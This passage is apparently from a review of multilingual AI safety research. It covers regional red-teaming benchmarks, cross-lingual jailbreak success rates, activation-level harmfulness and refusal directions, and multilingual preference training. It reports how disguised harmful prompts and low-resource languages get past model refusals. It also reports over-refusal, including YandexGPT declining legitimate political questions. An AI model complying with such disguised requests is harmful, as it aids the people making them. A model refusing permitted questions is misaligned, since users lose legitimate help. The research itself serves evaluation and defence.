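| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 28.0% | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.6% | 32.5% | 7.6% | 23.2% |
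| YandexGPT | 7.3% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 10.2% |

In Russian, GPT-4o was nearly ten times as likely to give an unsafe answer to a regional question as to a general one. Regional questions accounted for 464 of its 544 unsafe answers. A test using only the translated general questions would have missed most of these unsafe answers, even though the translators had put in local names.

The size of the difference depends partly on the grading. GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, and used separate criteria for regional questions. Its grades matched those of human graders about 90% of the time, but reasonable people disagree about which answers on disputed history are unsafe. YandexGPT, from a Russian company, did well on regional questions in Russian partly by declining to discuss them. It sometimes replied "I don't know" in Russian to a question in Kazakh, so Goloburda and colleagues suspected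 a separate filter. Such non-answers count as safe even when the user asked a legitimate question about politics.

Most models gave a smaller share of unsafe answers in Kazakh than in Russian, although Kazakh has far less text available for training. The models refused less often in Kazakh and tended to give general information, which suggests that they often didn't recognise the risk in the question. Better safety training in Kazakh is therefore an unlikely explanation. The questions about Russia also raised the Russian figures.

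For a fairer comparison, the researchers asked four models 500 direct harmful questions in Kazakh, in Russian and in a mixture of the two. Llama-3.1-70B gave 50 unsafe answers in Kazakh, 34 in Russian and 86 in the mixture. GPT-4o gave 8, 27 and 19. Code-switching is ordinary in Kazakhstan, and testing Llama in each language separately would have understated the risk to people who mix the two.

### Persian answers about antisemitism

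A translated prompt can sometimes reveal a local problem, provided that someone who knows the language chooses the words. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested this in March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. For its report *Lost in Translation*, the group asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 the same questions in English and Persian about the war and antisemitism.

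One question used a derogatory Persian adjective that means "Jewlike". The word is common enough in everyday Persian that it may appear many times in a model's training data without anyone objecting to it. In English, Gemini identified the word as an antisemitic slur. In Persian, it mostly discussed geopolitics and national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. A grader who didn't know the word could easily pass such an answer as balanced.

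Other differences had little to do with culture. ChatGPT's English answers contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers contained none. Several Persian answers described a war between the United States and Iran as a future possibility, although it had already begun. Any translated test that checked facts could have found this error.

ADL (2026) reported in July that all four chatbots it tested were worse at identifying and rejecting antisemitism in Persian. The examples are convincing, but the report gives no error rates, so we can't tell how often the problem occurs. The researchers used Gemini, one of the chatbots they were testing, to translate the Persian answers, then compared the answers by close reading. A native speaker reviewed a random sample of only 20, plus some of those quoted. The researchers also wrote the questions with a conspiracy-minded user in mind. Even the number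 of questions is unclear. ADL reports 800 answers from eight questions, but asking eight questions ten times in two languages on four chatbots would give 640. Ten questions would give 800, and one of the report's tables refers to a "Prompt 10".

### Differences in tone and values

A chatbot can also treat users differently without giving any of them a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations about subjective questions, such as whether to take a new job, in the 20 languages used most on its website. Claude labelled each conversation with the values its answers expressed, from a list of 339 that included encouragement and accuracy. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them on four scales, such as warmth against rigour. They adjusted for the task, the topic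 and the values the user expressed.

Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. The answers were most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. Two people with the same business plan could therefore get different impressions of how good it is if one asked in Hindi and the other in Russian.

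The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes an Anthropic study that found differences a pass-or-fail test of harmful requests would not detect. But the study doesn't measure refusals, and a warmer answer in Hindi isn't necessarily less safe. It may suit how people talk in Hindi, and Anthropic leaves open how much of the variation is desirable. The study's four scales also capture only 15% of the variation between conversations. Anthropic checked the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule out that the labels depend partly on the language.

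### Separating the language from the country

The main objection to XL-SafetyBench is that it covers only one country per language. Its Arabic prompts are all about the UAE, so the high attack success there could come from the language, the country or both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina. They also tested the models on the cultural cases for seven countries in English. On average, the models noticed 47.5% of the mistakes in either language, which suggests that unfamiliar customs were a bigger obstacle than the language of the request. They report no such comparison for the attack prompts.

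Each of those prompts had already worked on a chatbot from OpenAI or Google, so they may work better on newer models from the same companies than on Claude. This can't explain the whole ranking, because Llama and Mistral did worst and neither of their developers made any of the three chatbots. Selecting prompts this way could also affect comparisons between countries. Where the three chatbots refused more readily, the attacker had to find stronger disguises, and those prompts then went into that country's test.

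*ROK-FORTRESS*, a test from the company Scale AI and South Korea's AI safety institute, directly separates the effects of language and country. It includes 670 harmful tasks on subjects such as terrorism and organised crime, each in four versions: English or Korean, with American or Korean people, places and institutions. Another 565 tasks have no local content and differ only in language. Experts scored the possible harms in advance, and a panel of three models graded the answers of 14 models from 0 to 100.

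The results contradicted the researchers' expectations. Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. In English, all 14 models gave less harmful answers when the setting was Korean.

One likely reason is that the red-teamers had refined many of their prompts on American chatbots, and the disguises worked less well in Korean. When the researchers removed the disguises and asked directly, the five open models complied 6.0 points more often in Korean than in English. The closed models from American companies still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. On two other Korean test sets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, prompts adapted to Korea succeeded more often. KSAFE-MM used harmful requests written for Korea, whereas *ROK-FORTRESS* put Korean names into scenarios that also make sense in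 America. Swapping names can't produce a case like jeonse fraud, which has no American counterpart.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* recommends treating the failure rate measured with machine-translated prompts as a lower bound on the true rate. Its evidence is that guard models became much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages. But local content doesn't reliably weaken chatbots' own refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated prompts with versions that mention real local groups, events or institutions, in up to 59 languages. Attacks succeeded less often with the local versions on five of seven leading models for one set of prompts and on six of seven for the other.

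Even so, the local and generic versions often drew unsafe answers on different requests. With the rest of the wording held fixed, only 40 to 45% of the requests that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. About 45% of the rest succeeded only with the local name, so a translated test would have missed roughly 25 of every 100 successful requests. But those failures don't necessarily depend on local knowledge. Filling the same template with a different generic term also exposed new failures, and testing only one term per template missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer. Some of the extra failures found with local names may therefore have come from trying another wording.

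## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to act on it

A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Swahili may either not recognise the Swahili request as harmful, or recognise the harm but fail to refuse. "Recognise" here means only that harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different activations, not that the model understands harm as a person would.

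If a model fails to recognise harm in Swahili, harmful and harmless requests should produce much the same activations, and the model would have to learn more Swahili to tell them apart. If it recognises the harm but fails to act on it, the activations should differ, and a small adjustment should restore refusals of harmful requests without adding many refusals of harmless ones.

A model's answers alone can't show whether it failed to recognise harm or recognised it and failed to act on it. A harmful answer looks the same in both cases, and a harmless one may only mean that the model didn't engage with the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* includes an audit of harmless answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In English, 70.1% of these answers were genuine refusals. In six other languages,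 the share was between 23.3% and 60.8%, and more of the answers were unusable than in English. Researchers have therefore turned to the models' activations.

### Finding a harmfulness direction

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers pick one layer, run harmful prompts through the model and record the numbers at the last token, when the model has processed the whole prompt. They do the same with harmless prompts. Then they average each group, subtract one average from the other, and normalise the result, which means dividing it by its own length:

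v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

To score a new prompt, they project its activations onto v, multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding up the results.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and English prompts averaged (7, 1) when harmful and (4, −3) when harmless. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). A typical harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and a typical harmless one scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, it gets both right.

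Harmful Swahili prompts might average (5, 0), which gives a score of 3, while harmless ones still score about 0. The model answers both, even though their scores are well apart. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 for Swahili would fix this, as would adding 1.5 times v to the activations, which raises the scores to 4.5 and 1.5, on either side of the original threshold. But if harmful Swahili prompts also scored about 0, neither fix would work, because any threshold or shift that caught them would also catch the harmless prompts.

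### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Evidence that recognising harm and refusing a request can occur separately in a model first came from English. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It compared their activations at the end of the user's message with those at the end of the few formatting tokens that chat software adds after it.

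At the end of the message, the model's activations for harmful prompts that it went on to answer resembled those for other harmful prompts. By the end of the formatting that follows the message, they resembled those for harmless prompts that it answered. Harmless prompts that it wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations thus reflected first whether a prompt was harmful and then whether the model would refuse it.

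The researchers also took harmless prompts and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. The models normally began their answer with "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding a separate refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore seems to affect the model's assessment of the prompt, while the refusal direction seems to produce refusal wording. The refusal direction also varied less between kinds of harm than the harmfulness direction did, which suggests one shared refusal mechanism.

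### Harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues applied this method to low-resource languages. They built one harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23 languages they tested. The models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, refused about half as many harmful prompts in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

Outside English, the scores' ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts declined much less than refusals did. The probability that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one was above 0.85 in most languages. Even in the weakest low-resource cases, it was well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. In several languages, the direction separated the prompts well, but the model refused few of the harmful ones.

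Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the Swahili example. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, though languages in the lower tiers needed a larger addition.

The main weakness of this evidence is the choice of harmless prompts. They are everyday instructions from a general training set, so they differ from the harmful prompts in topic and vocabulary as well as in harmfulness. A direction that separates a question about weapons from a request for a packing list might mostly reflect the difference in topic.

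### Resetting the threshold

If the scores have only shifted, a few examples in the target language should be enough to find the new threshold. One or two harmful and one or two harmless examples often improved the threshold. With so few examples, keeping the shared direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than calculating a new direction for the language.

Aziz and colleagues then built a complete repair method. A small classifier reads the model's activations and decides whether a prompt is harmful. If it is, the method adds the harmfulness direction while the model writes its answer. The method doesn't change the model's parameters and increased response time by at most 2.2%.

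With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, the refusal rate in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful prompts, but only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. The table gives the difference between the two rates in percentage points, averaged over the six languages, so a model that refused everything would score 0.

| Model | No repair | Repair using high-resource languages only | Repair with 32 local examples of each kind |
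|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Qwen and Gemma improved a great deal without any local examples, but Llama got worse until it had some, so a threshold from other languages can't be relied on.

The prompts that still got through did so for different reasons in each model. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 93.7% of them harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 67.8% of them harmful, but the model didn't refuse even with the added push. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two causes. Moving the classifier's threshold could fix most of the remaining failures in Gemma but not in Qwen.

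Qwen did worst in Amharic. The classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful Amharic prompts, but the model refused only 32.2%. One likely reason is that Qwen writes Amharic badly. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers found severe corruption of the script in Qwen 2.5's Amharic answers. The judge counted garbled answers as failures to refuse, so some of the apparent failures to act on harm may be failed attempts to write a refusal.

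The repair also worked on prompts that native speakers had written or edited in Indonesian and three related languages. Refusals rose from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama. The classifiers missed only about 3% of the harmful prompts about regional sensitivities, such as religion and separatism. Models may therefore recognise some of the local harms that translated tests leave out, yet still answer. But the harmless prompts were again everyday instructions, so a classifier that flagged every mention of separatism, even in a pupil's history question, would have done just as well.

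### Weak separation as the cause

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute weaker safety outside English more to models failing to recognise harm than to failing to act on it. They translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages, creating a set that Aziz and colleagues later extended, and found that the refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced the share of harmful prompts it answered to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one.

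Since the direction was shared, Wang and colleagues concluded that safety is weaker outside English because models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the other group. A prompt with an average distance of 4 from its own group and 5 from the other scores (5 − 4)/5 = 0.2. English had the highest score in all three models, at 0.50 for Llama, 0.39 for Qwen and 0.31 for Gemma.

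Outside English, however, the scores don't track safety well:

| Model | German separation | Harmful German prompts answered | Yoruba separation | Harmful Yoruba prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.29 | 1.4% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

Llama and Qwen separated harmful prompts from harmless ones better in Yoruba than in German, but answered far more of the harmful prompts in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the separation score even though the group lies close to the harmless prompts. Whatever the reason for the higher score, weak separation by this measure can't be the whole reason the models answer more harmful prompts in some languages than in others.

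The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is also smaller than their conclusions suggest. The silhouette score reflects every difference between prompts, including topic and length, so two groups can score poorly overall and still separate almost perfectly along one direction. The teams also calculated their directions in nearly the same way, though one called the result a refusal direction and the other a harmfulness direction. Wang and colleagues describe their own analysis as "downstream" of the point where the model identifies harm, so the weakness they measured could be a weak refusal signal in a model that has already identified the harm.

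Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in their set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Separation was also much weaker in Bashkir (about 0.05) and Tajik (about 0.07) than in Belarusian (0.17).

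That looks like a recognition failure, but Ivanova also found that the signal most resembled the English one several layers after the tested layer in Bashkir and several layers before it in Tajik. A test at the layer that works best for English can therefore miss a signal that is present at another layer. The study covers one model and uses machine translations that no native speaker checked.

### Prompts that differ only in harm

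In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided mismatched topics by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length. For example, a 14-year-old might ask how to buy alcohol in one prompt and orange juice in the other. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages, sorted all 18 languages into four resource tiers, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

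For most languages in the upper three tiers, a simple classifier could still identify harmful prompts from the models' activations, scoring at least 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. This included third-tier languages in which the models answered many harmful prompts. Ifebi and colleagues call this pattern subthreshold activation, and it corresponds to the Swahili score of 3 in the worked example. Because the prompts in each pair shared a topic, this result is better evidence of a failure to act than the comparison with everyday instructions.

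In the lowest tier of languages, the models' recognition of harm broke down. The classifiers' accuracy fell close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu, and harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní barely formed separate groups at any layer. The harm signal also broke down when the researchers wrote Hindi and some other languages in Latin letters. They never found a case in which a strong harm signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model still failed to refuse.

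This conflicts with the results of Aziz and colleagues for Yoruba, where the harmfulness direction still worked in two of the same models. The choice of layers may explain some of the difference, because Aziz and colleagues measured in the middle of the network. The choice of harmless prompts probably explains more, because a model can tell a fraud request from a recipe by recognising a few familiar words but needs a fairly good grasp of Yoruba to tell two nearly identical sentences apart.

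It is harder to tell which failure occurs in Swahili. Ifebi and colleagues put the language in their third tier, but its harmful and harmless prompts were much less distinct from each other than in that tier's other languages, and the models answered nearly all the harmful ones. But Aziz and colleagues found that their classifier had caught 71% of the harmful Swahili prompts that Qwen still didn't refuse after the repair. Both teams relied on Google Translate and counted some confused answers as failures to refuse.

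Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct their translations into Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Twi, and write versions adapted to local culture. They measured how much of the English gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts remained in each language. In the worked example, the gap is 5 in English and 3 in Swahili, so 60% remains. In the models they tested, less than 10% remained in every case except Swahili in Llama, where 27% did. For Swahili in Qwen the figure was about −1%, because harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones.

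The gap is too small for a lower threshold to help. Oppong and colleagues nevertheless favour the view that models understand the requests but fail to act on that understanding. They point, for example, to a fluent Swahili answer in which Mistral complied with a harmful request. That answer shows that the model understood the words, but not that it recognised the request as harmful. They also measured only a single layer and used a direction based only on English, which may miss signals that the ten-language direction picks up.

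Adapting the prompts to local culture made little difference to these scores. In Llama, 27.3% of the signal remained for the literal Swahili prompts and 27.7% for the culturally adapted ones. For these models, the language seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the local content.

### Where refusals form in Sarvam-30B

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a model can recognise harm and still not refuse. Kompella and Mahajan studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model with 30 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

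In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions were almost the same in every language, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the Indian languages and 0.90 between those and English. The signal was weaker outside English, though. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages, roughly 60 to 67% of the English length. This is close to the 3-to-5 ratio in the worked example.

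Refusals took shape much later in the network, along a direction nearly at right angles to the harmfulness direction. Later layers have to convert the harm signal into a refusal signal, so a model like this can't refuse simply by comparing a harm score with a threshold. The conversion seems to depend on the language. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts, or experts. Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely linked to harm. English shared five to seven of its ten with each Indian language in a middle layer, but at most two in the last layer.

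Strengthening the early signal restored many refusals. When the researchers added the harmfulness direction once, the effect faded within about two layers. When they added it again for each token the model wrote, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size restored refusals for about 13% of the harmful prompts. Halving the output of a late component that works against refusal restored them for 54%, with little loss of fluency.

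Sarvam-30B's developers built it to handle these languages, so one would expect it to recognise harm in them well. The study can't show what happens in a language the model barely knows. The researchers found a similar arrangement of late components in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and a similar gap, with the model answering 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7% in English. They ran that model without written reasoning, so the finding about adding the signal at every token rests on Sarvam-30B alone.

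Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, reach a similar conclusion from chains of neurons that are active when a model refuses. In the two models they compared, languages that shared more of these chains with English tended to be safer, and strengthening the chains by retraining less than 1% of the parameters improved refusals. They argue that comprehension isn't the problem, and give the example of a model that correctly answers a general knowledge question in a language but complies with a harmful request in the same language. But a model can know enough of a language to answer a factual question and still miss the harm in a request. And because Miao and colleagues located the chains using examples of refusals, a shortage of chains in a language shows that refusal is weak but doesn't show that the model still recognises harm.

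The evidence suggests that models recognise harm but fail to act on it in languages they handle reasonably well, such as Hindi or Tamil. In languages such as Guaraní and Zulu, they probably also fail to recognise it, and no adjustment to the threshold would be enough.

### Small open models and frontier systems

All of these findings come from open models, because outside researchers can't read the activations of the leading commercial chatbots. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Aziz and colleagues warn that frontier models may work differently. The Sarvam-30B study extends some of these findings to a larger model with a different design, as do Yoo and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3-32B. Across nine languages, shifting Qwen3-32B's activations in the direction of its normal assistant behaviour reduced the share of harmful requests it clearly helped with from 51.1% to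 22.9%. When the shift was strong enough, a direction derived from English worked about as well as one derived from the user's own language. Since this direction relates to the assistant role and not to harm, weak refusals may also occur because models adopt that role less firmly in some languages.

Stronger models have seen more text in most languages, so they should fail to recognise harm less often. Failures to act on it may not decline at the same rate, because they depend on how well safety training has taught a model to refuse when it recognises harm. Model size is a poor guide to this, since Gemma-2-9B refused more than twice as many harmful prompts in low-resource languages as Llama-3.1-8B, which is nearly as large.

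The studies of harmfulness and refusal directions also used single prompts. Recent commercial models still fail in longer conversations, and these studies can't show whether that is because the models stop recognising the harm or because they still recognise it but stop refusing.

A tester without access to activations can still get a partial answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* includes a check in which the model summarises a request's harmful goal in English and labels its intent. If a chatbot labels a Swahili request as harmful in that check but complies when a user sends it, the chatbot can probably recognise the harm. But the check asks the model to look for harm, which an ordinary request doesn't, so passing it doesn't prove that the model recognises the harm in normal use.

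## Whether more languages in training or filtering close the gap

A developer whose chatbot refuses fewer harmful requests in Swahili than in English can retrain the model or add a filter. Retraining usually means adding safety examples in more languages. The filter can be a guard model that checks each message either in the original Swahili or in English translation.

### How preference optimisation works

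Many recent experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one preferred and one rejected. For the 14-year-old who asks how to buy alcohol, the preferred answer might explain that shops can't sell to them, and the rejected answer might suggest ways around the law. Training adjusts the model to make this loss smaller:

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

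P is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and P₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. Each ratio therefore measures how much more or less likely the answer has become. As before, σ turns any number into a probability.

At the start both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the refusal four times as likely and the unsafe answer half as likely. The difference between the logarithms is then 1.39 + 0.69, or 2.08. The loss falls to 0.12 if β is 1, but only to 0.59 if β is 0.1. A low β thus lets the model move further from the frozen copy, because further changes can still reduce the loss a lot.

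The loss depends only on the pairs in the training set. If they are all in English, the model's behaviour in Swahili changes only through cross-lingual transfer. If every preferred answer is a refusal, the loss does not discourage over-refusal.

### Two experiments from 2024

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested whether translated safety examples would help Llama 2 7B. They translated an English set of human preferences into other languages. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate good answers, and trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score its answers. They evaluated the model in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu.

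| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was small before safety training and grew during it. Reinforcement learning undid most of the earlier gain in the low-resource languages, probably because the reward model did no better than guessing there. It picked the better of two answers 49.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% in the high-resource languages.

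Shen and colleagues concluded that the problem starts in pretraining, which includes too little text in low-resource languages for the model to learn much from safety examples later. As evidence, they fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 that had received extra pretraining on multilingual text. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra text did not narrow the gap.

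The percentages also leave out irrelevant answers. After fine-tuning, only 28.2% of answers in the low-resource languages were relevant. The experiment shows that safety examples do little for a model that can hardly converse in a language, which was true of Llama 2 in Hausa but is less true of newer models.

Aakanksha and colleagues had better results in the same year with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model. They trained it in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Hindi and Arabic, none of which is low-resource. They took 100 prompts per language from Aya Red-teaming, a set written by native speakers, and had a language model write variations, which gave 5,457 safety examples. They mixed these with about 30,000 pairs on ordinary requests.

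Fine-tuning followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7%, and GPT-4 preferred the new model's ordinary answers to the original's 71% of the time. DPO without fine-tuning did worse on both measures. On prompts from native speakers, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi but only 32.1% in French, so the languages with less text improved more. Harmful answers to French prompts about local harms became more common.

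GPT-4 graded these results, but human graders were stricter. In a sample, the humans marked 56.7% of the original model's answers and 30.5% of the trained model's as harmful, while GPT-4 marked 30.8% and 14.4%. Both sets of grades show an improvement, but by the human count the trained model gave harmful answers about twice as often as GPT-4's grading suggests.

In the same experiment, training only on local examples surprisingly worked better than training only on global ones, even against global harms. The model trained on local examples gave harmful answers to 7.6% of local prompts and 8.0% of global ones, compared with 10.7% and 12.2% for the model trained on global examples. Examples that depend on local knowledge may therefore be worth collecting even for a developer who cares mostly about global harms.

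### English-only training against training in 12 languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tests transfer more directly. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. Language models wrote the whole dataset. The training set has 2,889 pairs per language, and the test set has 1,400 prompts per language.

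The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so that the models answered most harmful prompts. They then applied DPO with different mixtures of languages. The table shows average attack success rates. The western languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the eastern ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

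| Training | Pairs | 8B, western | 8B, eastern | 70B, western | 70B, eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama as Meta released it | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Refusals removed | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six western languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
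| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone isn't enough. For the 70B model, training in all 12 languages clearly worked best. In Slovenian, attacks succeeded 19.8% of the time after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12.

Their results for the 8B model don't fit that conclusion. Across all the languages, its attack success rate averaged 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training in all 12. This may be partly because the English-only version often stopped answering in the user's language. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal to a Slovenian prompt counts as safe, although the user may not be able to read it.

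The 12-language set also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement could come from the extra examples. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also trained the 8B model on single languages, with the same number of pairs for each. English training transferred best. It left attack success at 6.2% in Latvian, while training only on Latvian left it at 35.0% in English. Transfer was also stronger between related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

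Both models had been through Meta's safety training before someone removed their refusals, so a little English training may have restored behaviour they had already learned. A model that had never learned to refuse in Slovenian might need more training.

Training in all 12 languages lowered the average score on Global MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, by only 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 70B model. But the 8B model's writing became less correct, mostly in the eastern languages. The evaluation doesn't cover over-refusal, a serious omission because every preferred answer is a refusal.

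### Training in 44 languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* covers many more languages and does measure over-refusal. Its training data began as 2,000 harmful English prompts. Language models often refuse to translate such prompts, so the researchers first replaced the harmful words with labelled blanks. The alcohol prompt would become a question about how a 14-year-old can buy a certain kind of product. A model translated these harmless templates into each language, then filled the blanks with harmful items for one set of prompts and harmless items for another.

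The researchers fine-tuned four small models on the results in 44 languages, together with general instructions, and then applied DPO. These are the figures for a separate test in 60 languages, with a mathematics test as a measure of general ability:

| Model | Attack success, before → after | Over-refusal, before → after | Mathematics score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
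| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Attack success fell in all four, and languages that weren't in the training data improved almost as much as those that were. This is the best evidence that broad training can improve safety in languages for which nobody has written safety examples. Fine-tuning alone had raised Llama's over-refusal rate to 14.1%, and DPO reversed most of that increase. The drop in mathematics performance remained, perhaps because the general instructions in the mixture were poor.

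Other methods have had less consistent results. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) combines edits to a small part of a model's parameters with a preference method that pulls other languages towards English. With the combination, of 313 harmful prompts given to Llama-3.2-1B, the number that drew unsafe answers fell from 69 to 10 in Thai but only from 179 to 96 in Bengali, and stayed at 109 in Hebrew.

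Training a model on refusals can even make it less safe, so developers have to test the result in each language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, models were trained to imitate another model's refusals, and the success rate of attacks on MultiJail rose by up to 16.6 percentage points. Removing borderline refusals from the training data reduced or reversed the increase.

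### Translating the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some developers use these reasoning traces in safety training. The trace for the alcohol prompt might start with the user's age, then cite the rule on helping minors break the law, and end with a decision to refuse. If all the traces are in English, the model has not been trained on those steps in Thai, even if it reasons in Thai.

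Al Sahili (2026) tested this in a five-week project, reported in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*. The project started with STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 English examples with reasoning traces. Al Sahili trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on several versions of the set, then measured its average share of safe answers on two sets of harmful prompts in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

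| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English only | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated prompts, English reasoning | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated prompts and reasoning | 82.6% | 84.2% |

Most of the gain over English-only training came from translating the prompts. Translating the reasoning as well added only 2.1 points on one test and 1.0 on the other. Such small differences could come from the automated judge or the machine translation, and Hindi didn't always follow the pattern. The multilingual versions may have done better partly because translation multiplied the number of training examples. The model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English too, which would fit that explanation.

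Safe reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer. *ACTR* (2026) describes models that reason towards a safe response but then give an answer that doesn't match, so it trains the reasoning and the answer together.

### Guard models that read many languages

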